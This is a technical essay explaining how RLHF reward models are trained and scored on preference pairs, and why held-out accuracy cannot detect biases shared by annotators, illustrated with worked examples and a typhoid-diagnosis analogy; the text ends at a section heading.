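# Why held-out preference accuracy cannot detect biases shared by annotators, and what can

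## How reward models are trained and scored on preference pairs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and estimates, as a single number, how well the answer would fare if an annotator compared it with others. Chatbot developers use these numbers to train language models, in a family of methods called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer an annotator chose. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. To test the reward model, developers set some pairs aside before training. Its held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher than the other.

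Developers need a reward model because they have no formula for a good answer. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that this objective makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. Automatic measures did little better on the paper's task of summarising Reddit posts. ROUGE, a standard score based on word overlap with a reference summary, agreed with annotators on about 57% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. People can judge answers directly, and Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But people are too slow to score every answer produced in training. Stiennon's annotators spent thousands of hours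 making about 65,000 comparisons, while a single run of training against the reward model required scores for a million summaries.

### From prompts to a trained policy

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the reward model for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, using about 33,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from annotators. For each prompt, language models already tuned on human-written examples produced several answers, and one of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine of them from best to worst. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36.

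The reward model starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then train the model on the preference pairs.

Developers then use the scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the answers, or to select among its answers. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both OpenAI teams subtracted from the score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, partly to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on. In a simpler method, best-of-N, developers draw N answers from a policy and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Stiennon and colleagues tried this with N as high as 2,048. Lambert's *Lecture 2* also describes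 a middle course, rejection sampling, in which developers collect the top-scoring answers and train the policy to imitate them.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Annotators do not supply scores, only choices. The link between the two comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(annotator prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

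Here x is the prompt, a and b are the two answers, and r(x, a) is the score the reward model gives to answer a. The function σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose a is the answer the annotator chose. The loss for that pair, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

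If the chosen answer in a pair scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring answer. The loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss would have been about 1.17. Training changes the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, so the unexpected label changes them a little more than twice as much as the expected one (0.69 against 0.31).

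The predicted preference depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 give the same 69%. Because a raw score means nothing by itself, Stiennon's team shifted theirs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. If annotators would split 69 to 31 on a pair, the average loss on that pair is lowest when the gap is 0.8. Training therefore moves the scores towards whatever annotators tend to choose, regardless of why they choose it.

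### What held-out accuracy measures

Held-out accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the answer labeled as preferred a higher score than the other, regardless of the size of the gap. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* calls this check "preference agreement" and describes it as the oldest way of evaluating a reward model. It reports that one strong reward model agreed with 76.4% to 77.6% of the labels on 985 test prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, across runs that differed only in how many pairs the computer processed at once.

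Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, and small test sets add to the uncertainty. For two widely used datasets, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) lists 2,332 test pairs (Anthropic Helpful) and 915 (HelpSteer3), excluding ties. At 72% accuracy, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about ±1.8 points on Anthropic Helpful and ±2.9 on HelpSteer3.

Measured accuracy also depends on how developers split the data. At a minimum, they must split it by pair, so that nothing from a test pair enters training. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained small classifiers, simpler than full reward models, to predict preferences from a language model's internal states. An early version scored 84.5%, but its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. With the data split by pair, the corrected score was 61.5%.

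Splitting the data by pair is still not strict enough when several pairs share a prompt. If an annotator ranks nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, some of which can end up in training and others in the test set. A model could then do well by memorising which answers had won before. Ouyang and colleagues found that this repetition also caused problems within training. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all of a prompt's pairs as one unit. Splitting by prompt keeps all of a prompt's pairs in the same set. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) reports removing 2,245 of 24,806 pairs from a final test set because their prompts also occurred elsewhere in the data.

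Splitting by user is stricter still, though "user" has two meanings here. For InstructGPT it meant the customer who wrote the prompt, and no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test data. In work on personalised reward models it means the person whose preferences the model is meant to predict. Half of the 2,000 test pairs in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) come from simulated users who appeared in training, and half come from 20 who did not. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also measures accuracy on held-out users. Neither kind of split is the same as holding out annotators, which Ouyang's team tried in a separate experiment.

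On a clean split, held-out accuracy shows whether the reward model has learned something about the labels that carries over to new pairs or has just memorised the old ones. It is also useful for choosing between designs. Stiennon's team used it to find that doubling the training data added about 1.1 points and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. Many developers also test their reward models on public benchmarks built by others, such as *RewardBench 2* (2025).

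### Why 70–75% was a normal score

InstructGPT's reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the annotators who supplied their training data. Random guessing would score 50%, but the result is better than that comparison suggests because the annotators often disagreed with each other.

| Who was compared | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, on training pairs | Stiennon and colleagues | 72% |
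| Two researchers | Stiennon and colleagues | 73% ± 4 |
| An annotator and a researcher | Stiennon and colleagues | 77% ± 2 |
| Two annotators who supplied training data | Ouyang and colleagues | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Two annotators from a separately hired group | Ouyang and colleagues | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

These figures average over easy and hard pairs. In the summarisation project, the least proficient annotators agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and the best annotators agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest. Most pairs received only one label, and a second person would have reversed a test label more than a quarter of the time. On one set of summaries, the larger of the project's reward models agreed with a given annotator 70.8% of the time, about as often as other annotators did (68.6%).

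A reward model's held-out accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree, because the model can learn to predict the majority choice, which tends to match a given label more often than another annotator's choice does. Suppose annotators are interchangeable and label separately, and two of them agree 72% of the time. If every pair splits them in the same proportion, that proportion is about 83 to 17, and a model that always picks the majority's answer scores 83%. If instead they are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the best possible score is 72%. The actual ceiling lies between these two figures. Stiennon's team found that the majority choice of three annotators matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for one annotator.

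These figures describe projects from 2020 and 2022. They show why a score in the low seventies was respectable on single human labels, but they are not a standard for datasets labeled or filtered differently.

### How developers collect labels now

Human labelling has become more elaborate. Companies typically buy it from specialist vendors, who follow long written instructions and deliver the labels in weekly batches. Some companies also collect choices from ordinary users of their products. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent public source of human preferences. Its 2025 edition, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used more than 6,400 annotators and required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming ones. Three to five people judged each pair, on a scale from the first response being "much better" to the second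 being "much better", and gave a short written reason. They could search the web but not consult a language model.

The team then kept the three labels that agreed most and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely. On the remaining 40,476 pairs, the annotators' agreement was 0.89, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Because the filtering had already removed much of the disagreement, this figure cannot be compared with the 72% from 2020.

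AI models now do much of the labelling as well. A developer gives a language model the prompt and both answers, often with a written principle to apply, and asks which answer is better. Alternatively, the model rates each answer separately and the developer builds pairs from the ratings, as in UltraFeedback, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. AI labels appeal to developers because they cost less. Lambert estimates that a human label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label under a cent. Some projects combine the two. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes 40 million pairs for which human supervision guided AI annotators. For mathematics and similar subjects, developers can automatically pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, without an annotator.

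The leading companies do not disclose their mix of human and AI labels, though Lambert reports that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he says that human labels are noisier, while AI labels are more consistent but systematically biased.

### The recorded label and the correct preference

The recorded label is the choice an annotator made. The correct preference is the choice the developers want the reward model to track, such as which answer is more accurate and useful. One answer can be better than the other even if both are wrong. The Bradley-Terry loss and held-out accuracy use the recorded label, not the correct preference.

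Whether a preference label can be mistaken depends on the annotator's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority, as representatives of the public, to settle how a system should behave. Labels can be wrong in the first two roles, but in the third the annotators' decision can itself set the standard, so it makes less sense to ask whether it matches a correct preference. Stiennon's team clearly had the first role in mind, since they defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired annotators because they could not make all the comparisons themselves.

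The researchers had reason to watch for differences between their judgments and the annotators', because in earlier work on the same method, annotators had rated highly summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Careful annotators can produce such a gap by following their instructions. While collecting training labels for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when their criteria conflicted. But they really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness, so they asked annotators to put those first in the final evaluation.

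## Random labelling errors and biases that annotators share

An annotator may pick the worse of two answers by accident, for example by misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. Such errors are random label noise. They are unrelated to the content of the answers, and one annotator's errors do not predict another's. A shared bias is a tendency common to the annotators. If most of them favour longer answers, they will tend to mislabel the same pairs by choosing the longer answer when it is worse.

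A single annotator can also have a quirk, such as a dislike of bulleted lists, that colleagues lack. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates these errors by writing each judgement as a sum. In simplified form:

judgement = true quality + common bias + own bias + noise

All annotators share the common bias. An individual bias belongs to one annotator and persists across their judgements, while noise varies each time. Asking the same annotator to judge an item twice therefore reveals noise but not their individual bias. Asking a second annotator reveals the individual bias, but not a bias that both share.

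The sum assumes that each answer has one true quality, but sometimes annotators just have different tastes, and then neither label is an error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. Not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators disagreed about the better answer on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, often finding more than one. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements sampled from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while factual mistakes and other outright errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24%. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as style, complexity or a prompt with more than one sensible reading.

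The researchers assigned these causes based on their own interpretation, and they agreed only moderately with each other (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6). The method starts from disagreements, so it will miss a bias that leads everyone to the same wrong choice. A preference about length can be both a personal taste and a shared bias. Zhang and colleagues note that individuals often disagree about how long an answer should be, even though earlier work found that annotators as a group favour long ones. That group tendency is a shared bias if the developers want the reward model to ignore length.

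### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated, and valid if the result is right. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and argues that the field often treats evidence of reliability as evidence of validity. Agreement between annotators is a popular measure because a team can calculate it without knowing any correct answers. But an agreement rate or a kappa only compares labels with other labels, so it doesn't measure whether the labels are correct.

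Suppose two annotators each mislabel 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). If a shared bias makes them mislabel the same pairs, they agree on 100%, though their labels are still only 80% accurate. *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that random errors change when people repeat the labelling, which lowers agreement, while systematic errors recur. Agreement measures were not designed to detect systematic errors.

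One example is SummEval, a public dataset of 1,600 machine-written summaries, produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, calculated how reliable each panel's average rating was, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For coherence, the reliability was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowdworkers. Yet the correlation between the two panels' averages was only 0.01 to 0.07, depending on the quality rated.

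Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the other four, so they were not clicking at random. But their ratings varied with the news article and barely at all with the system that had written the summary, which is a poor sign in a test meant to compare systems. Narayanan could not identify the cause, and does not claim that the experts were right. The experts rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see their colleagues' scores from the first. A standard measure of their agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, but it would have risen whether they corrected real mistakes or just followed one another.

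Systematic errors also affect the accuracy of models trained on the labels. Reidsma and Carletta simulated this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using 3,000 items whose correct labels they knew. They corrupted the labels, trained a neural network on 2,000 items, and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted and the correct labels. When the simulated annotators made random mistakes, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because it had ignored the mistakes and its correct predictions were counted as errors wherever a test label was wrong. When the annotators overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too, and at lower levels of agreement it appeared more accurate than it was. The level at which this happened depended on how strongly the items' features predicted the correct labels. If they predicted them weakly, scores could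 be inflated even with a kappa above 0.8, which many researchers treated as a guarantee of quality.

### What averaging removes

People often handle unreliable labels by collecting more of them for each pair. If three annotators each have an independent 20% chance of error, their majority choice is wrong only 10.4% of the time, and with five annotators it is wrong 5.8% of the time. If the 20% comes from a bias they all share, the majority is wrong 20% of the time however many people vote.

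Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose k annotators score the same item, each with an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two annotators' errors. The variance of their average error adds up k variances and k(k − 1) covariances and divides by k²:

Var(average error) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With ρ = 0 this is σ²/k, which shrinks towards zero as the panel grows. With a positive ρ, only the second term in the brackets shrinks, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Setting the result equal to σ²/n and solving for n gives the number of fully independent annotators who would do equally well:

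effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Arbuzov takes the case of 12 evaluators whose similar training gives their biases a correlation of 0.9. Their effective number is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.9), or about 1.1. Meanwhile their independent noise averages down to 0.29 of one person's (1/√12). The panel's verdicts become much steadier, but they are almost as biased as those of a single member. Hiring more people of the same sort would not help:

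| Correlation between errors | 3 annotators | 12 annotators | 100 annotators | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

A bias that every evaluator holds to exactly the same degree is worse still, and Arbuzov leaves it out of the formula because averaging removes none of it. The correlation between annotators' errors is also hard to estimate in practice, because a team has to know which labels are errors and can't tell that from agreement between the annotators.

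### InstructGPT's test on unseen annotators

Holding out annotators is a stricter check than holding out pairs. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four of them, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They did this with each group held out in turn, using three random seeds. Accuracy was 69.6% ± 0.9 on the held-out groups, compared with 72.4% ± 0.4 on the annotators whose labels were used for training.

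If the reward models had mainly learned the quirks of particular annotators, accuracy on new annotators would have dropped towards 50%. It dropped by 2.8 points, so most of what the models had learned applied to the new annotators too. This is good evidence against overfitting to individuals, but not against a bias that all five groups share. If every annotator gives extra credit for length, a reward model can learn that bias from any four groups, and learning it will improve the model's accuracy on the fifth.

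The groups had a lot in common. OpenAI hired the contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and screened them partly on how often their rankings matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75%. The contractors followed the same written instructions, asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and used the same web interface. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia.

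Screening for agreement with the researchers probably improved the labels where the researchers were right, but it also favoured applicants who shared their blind spots. Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators from the same vendors without the screening test, and this group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original annotators did. That makes it less likely that screening alone explains the result, although it compares finished models and does not test the reward model. The team said that the effects of different instructions and interface designs needed more study. A more demanding version of the five-group test would vary the instructions, interface design and source of recruits between groups.

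### Why fewer errors can do more harm

The share of wrong labels is a poor guide to the damage they cause. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which an AI annotator reads medical notes and records whether each patient had a bad reaction to a drug. The true effect of the new drug, measured as a coefficient in a logistic regression, was 1.0. The researchers then estimated it from the labels of three annotators:

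| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions in patients on the new drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions in patients on the new drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The random annotator made more than twice as many errors as either of the others, but its estimate was the closest to the truth. The two systematic annotators were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to illustrate the point, so the simulation shows what can happen but not how often. They found a milder version of the problem in real data when they had eight language models grade essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from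 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' grades, compared with 0.44 with the original human grades. The model whose grades correlated best with the human grades did not give the estimate closest to 0.44.

Random noise did harm here by pulling the estimate towards zero. It similarly shrinks the score gaps in a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Suppose 90% of careful annotators would prefer answer a to answer b, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If a random 15% of labels flip, the recorded split becomes 78 to 22 and the gap shrinks to about 1.3. But a still scores higher than b, and with enough data it will do so at any flip rate below 50%.

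A shared bias can reverse the order of two answers. If the better answer deserves a lead of 0.8 points, it should win 69% of the choices. But if annotators add one point to the other answer for its length, the better answer trails by 0.2 points and wins only 45%. With more labels, the reward model would only learn the wrong order more reliably.

### Repeated review under a shared bias

Some annotation teams have other people or AI models review labels and approve or reject them. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop these reviews, and analyses what happens when the reviewers share the original annotator's bias. In one example, the first annotator wrongly chooses the longer of two answers, and two reviewers with the same bias towards longer answers approve the choice. A system that counts the approvals as independent evidence becomes more confident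 in the wrong label with each one.

In Yang and colleagues' model, the log-odds that a reviewer approves a label are w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong, where w measures how well the reviewer can tell the difference. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to these log-odds. A reviewer therefore approves a wrong label with probability σ(d − w), which is more than half when d is greater than w. Someone who ignores the bias adds w to their log-odds that the label is right after each approval and subtracts w after each rejection. Yang and colleagues prove that when d is greater than w, this person's confidence in a wrong label approaches 100% as reviews accumulate.

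For instance, let w = 1 and d = 2. Reviewers then approve a wrong label 73% of the time. After seven approvals and three rejections, a person who started at even odds has reached log-odds of 4, or 98% confidence in the wrong label.

Allowing for the bias prevents this false certainty but doesn't show whether the label is right. With the same numbers, unbiased reviewers would approve a right label 73% of the time, just as biased reviewers would approve a wrong one, so reviews can't distinguish the two cases. A person who starts with even odds on the label and a 30% chance that the bias is present will end up 70% confident that the label is right, however many reviews come in. Only a different kind of evidence, which the bias doesn't affect in the same way, can settle the question.

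The proof assumes that the bias is stronger than the reviewers' ability to spot the error, and how often this holds is an empirical question. Yang and colleagues give one example from the adversarial part of LLMBar, a test of how well AI judges match human preferences. Follow-up judgements supported the initial choice in 68.8% of cases when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so they were almost no help in detecting errors. In a different dataset, of relevance ratings, support was 17 percentage points higher for correct labels, so review did help distinguish them from incorrect ones.

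### Three hard cases

Annotators can share a bias because they follow the same guidelines. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a plain answer was available. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this came partly from their own instructions, which told annotators to reward epistemic humility. If the developers did not want this much hedging, even annotators who followed the instructions perfectly would produce labels that depart from the correct preference in a consistent direction, which is a shared bias. The same labels would be correct if the developers did want it, so the data alone cannot show whether the labels are biased.

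There is firmer evidence that instructions affect both training and test data. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 language benchmarks for which crowdworkers had written questions after seeing a few examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a benchmark's instructions followed one dominant wording pattern, such as "How long...". The same patterns appeared in 59% of the training questions and 62% of the test questions. For two benchmarks, the pattern was much rarer in questions that people wrote without seeing any examples. The percentages do not carry over to preference labels, because these workers were writing questions rather than choosing between answers, but shared instructions can introduce the same flaw into training and test preference labels too.

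Suppose that on pairs where the longer answer is worse, 60% of annotators always choose it and 40% never do. Two random annotators will agree on only 52% of these pairs, so the bias could easily be mistaken for noise or a difference of taste. Unlike ordinary noise, however, this bias causes more errors when labels are combined by majority vote. One label is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and the majority of eleven 75%. If only 40% of annotators held the bias, voting would reduce the errors. For binary labels, a bias therefore counts as shared if it is common enough to change the typical choice, even if not everyone holds it. InstructGPT's five-group test could expose such a bias if its holders were concentrated in one or two groups, but not if every group had about the same proportion.

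When one AI model labels everything, its quirks affect every label, so the difference between a quirk and a shared bias disappears. The labels may also contain very little random noise. Elangovan and colleagues had Claude 3 Sonnet label items from a reading-inference dataset 20 times each, at a setting that encourages varied output. Its labels agreed with one another at 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but its majority label agreed with the human majority at only 0.72. Even on items where all the human annotators had chosen the same label, that agreement was 0.83. Asking the model again would therefore reveal few of its disagreements with people.

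Using several AI models as judges helps less than using the same number of independent judges, because the models' errors are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of online shopping labels, reports an average error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an equivalent of 2.18 for nine judges. *RoPoLL* (2026) calculates that an unlimited number of judges like the 13 it tested would be equivalent to about 2.0 independent judges on two datasets with human labels, and about 1.4 on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from GPT-4.

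## Why held-out accuracy cannot reveal a shared bias

Collecting more labels does not average away a shared bias, and testing a reward model on held-out pairs does not expose one. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The test labels come from the same process as the training labels, with the same or similar annotators following the same instructions.
2. That process makes errors that depend on some feature of the answers, such as length, and the reward model can read the feature.
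3. Held-out accuracy counts only how often the model agrees with the recorded labels.

Suppose a reward model has learned from its training data that annotators favour long answers. If annotators chose the worse answer in a test pair because it was longer, the model will tend to choose it too and be marked correct. A model that had learned the correct preference would choose the better answer and be marked wrong. Learning the bias therefore does not lower held-out accuracy, and may even raise it.

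### An example with 1,000 pairs

Suppose a test set has 1,000 pairs in which one answer is longer than the other. The longer answer is better in 700 pairs and worse in 300. Annotators choose the longer answer in all 700 pairs where it is better and in 200 of the 300 where it is worse.

| Number of pairs | Better answer | Annotators' choice |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | Longer | Longer |
| 200 | Shorter | Longer |
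| 100 | Shorter | Shorter |

Here is how three possible reward models would do:

| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the longer answer | 90% | 70% |
| Always picks the better answer | 80% | 100% |
| Always makes the annotators' choice | 100% | 80% |

A developer who went by held-out accuracy would rank the perfect model last, ten points behind a rule that ignores everything except length.

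A larger test set would narrow the confidence interval around the length rule's score, but the score would still be 20 points too high. The 95% interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9% with 1,000 pairs and from 89.8% to 90.2% with 100,000.

The bias has to be fairly strong to reverse the ranking. If annotators wrongly chose the longer answer in only 100 of the 300 pairs, the length rule would score 80% and the perfect model 90%. The two would score the same if annotators mislabeled half of the 300. Below that point, held-out accuracy ranks the models correctly but still overstates how often the length rule is right.

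### What a held-out score implies about true accuracy

The example follows from a short formula. Let A be the held-out accuracy, m the share of pairs on which the model is wrong, e the share on which the recorded label is wrong, and b the share on which both are wrong. With only two answers to choose from, the model agrees with the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. At least one of them is wrong on m + e − b of the pairs, so both are right on 1 − m − e + b. Adding the pairs on which both are wrong gives

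A = 1 − m − e + 2b

For the length rule, m is 0.3 and e is 0.2. The rule repeats all of the annotators' errors, so b is also 0.2 and A is 0.9. The perfect model has m = 0 and b = 0, so it scores 0.8.

True accuracy is 1 − m, which equals A + e − 2b by the formula. Since b is between 0 and e, true accuracy lies between A − e and A + e. If 20% of the labels are wrong, a held-out accuracy of 74% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 54% to 94%.

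A perfect model scores 1 − e, so any model that scores higher must repeat some of the annotators' errors. When A is above 1 − e, the upper limit on true accuracy therefore falls to 2 − A − e. For the length rule, true accuracy can be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

Held-out accuracy exceeds true accuracy by 2b − e, so it is too high if the model repeats more than half of the wrong labels and too low if it repeats fewer. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated both cases with error rates typical of work such as mapping land from satellite images. The classifier's true accuracy was 80%, and 10% of the reference labels were wrong. The classifier appeared to be 74% accurate when its errors were unrelated to the label errors, and 90% accurate when the wrong labels all fell on cases it also got wrong. The formula gives the same results with b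 at 2% and 10%, respectively.

Foody also tested a classifier no better than a coin toss against reference labels that were 30% wrong. He scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect classifier. When the classifier and the labels shared errors, it scored as high as 0.65.

### The correction for independent errors

If the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators', a simple correction recovers the true accuracy. Write T for true accuracy. The model and the label are then both right on T(1 − e) of the pairs and both wrong on (1 − T)e, so

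A = T(1 − e) + (1 − T)e, which rearranges to T = (A − e) / (1 − 2e)

In this case, label errors do little harm to comparisons between models. As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, A rises whenever T does, so the better model gets the better score. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) shows that accuracy measured on noisy labels can be a robust guide when the chance of an error depends only on the correct label. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) shows that, if every label has the same chance of being flipped and that chance is below one half, a classifier that learns to predict the noisy labels as well as possible also learns to predict the true ones. A length bias violates both conditions, because it makes the chance of an error depend on the answers.

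The correction gives (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 100%, for the perfect model, which is right, but it gives (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.6, or 117%, for the length rule, which is impossible.

A developer who sees an impossible result can tell that the errors are not independent, but a biased model can also produce a believable result. Suppose a model picks the longer answer in a random 80% of pairs and the shorter one in the rest. It agrees with 740 of the 1,000 labels, so its held-out accuracy is 74%. The correction raises this to 90%, but the model's true accuracy is 62%.

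The correction also requires the developer to know e, which takes a set of labels that are known to be correct.

### Why the labels alone cannot settle the question

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no statistic computed only from the judges' own scores, however sophisticated, can reveal a bias the judges share. Their short proof concerns several judges who give numerical scores to answers to the same prompt.

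Suppose three judges give a long answer 7, 8 and 9 points. Perhaps its quality is 8, and the judges' errors are −1, 0 and +1. Or perhaps its quality is 6, and their errors are +1, +2 and +3 because all three give two extra points for length. Both explanations produce the same scores. We can reinterpret a whole set of answers in the same way, by taking two points off the assumed quality of each long answer and adding two to each judge's error, then doing the reverse for an equal number of short answers so that average quality and average error stay the same. Since every score is unchanged, nothing computed from the scores, including averages, correlations and measures of disagreement, can show which explanation is true.

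A judge's score is the answer's quality q plus an error, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt. If h is any function of the answer that averages zero, adding h to q and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves the scores unchanged. Afrin and Shihab conclude that identifying such a shared error takes either an outside source of information about quality or extra assumptions.

The same limit holds for preference labels. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model so that each annotator adds a personal bonus to any answer with a certain feature. They prove that the votes determine the differences between annotators' bonuses, provided the annotators' comparisons overlap enough. But the votes do not determine the average bonus. Suppose a long answer beats a short one in 77% of votes. This could happen because the long answer deserves a lead of 1.2 points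 and the annotators are unbiased, or because it deserves a lead of only 0.2 points and the annotators add a full point for length.

Held-out accuracy has this limit because it depends only on the recorded labels and the model's choices. Suppose there is a second world in which the longer answer really is better in 900 of the 1,000 pairs and the annotators never make a mistake. They would record the same 1,000 labels. If the training labels were also the same, developers would get the same reward model and the same held-out accuracy. The length rule scores 90% in both worlds, but its true accuracy is 70% in the first and 90% in the second.

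A developer can get around this limit by making an assumption, for example that length has no value in itself. Ferrara and colleagues' training method relies on such a choice, because the developer names the feature and either keeps the rate at which the original model produced it or sets a target rate. They describe this as a normative decision that cannot be derived from the labels. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, also treats shared errors as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. In simulations, however, its own test was less affected than the alternatives.

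### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new diagnostic test against an older, unreliable one. The usual reference for typhoid fever is blood culture, which gives no false alarms but misses about half of cases. Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, constructed an example to show how these missed cases affect the evaluation of a new test.

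In the example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have typhoid. The new test detects 160 of them, so its true sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) is 80%. Blood culture detects 100 of them. If the two tests' misses are unrelated, the new test detects 80 of those 100 patients, and a researcher who treats blood culture as the truth will correctly estimate the new test's sensitivity at 80%.

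Now suppose that the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4. The new test still detects 160 patients, but they include 96 of the 100 whom blood culture detected and only 64 of the 100 whom it missed. The researcher measures a sensitivity of 96%. The other 64 patients count as false alarms, although the new test was right about them. Similarly, the perfect reward model is marked wrong when it disagrees with a wrong label.

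The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption, and Storey and colleagues say the real figure is largely unknown. They think some correlation is likely, because different typhoid tests often detect related biological markers. They also tried a second reference test, which misclassifies 15% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones. Against this reference, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 51.0% if the errors are independent and 78.6% if their correlation is 0.7. The second figure is close to the true 80% only because two distortions happen to cancel out.

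### Test labels made with more care

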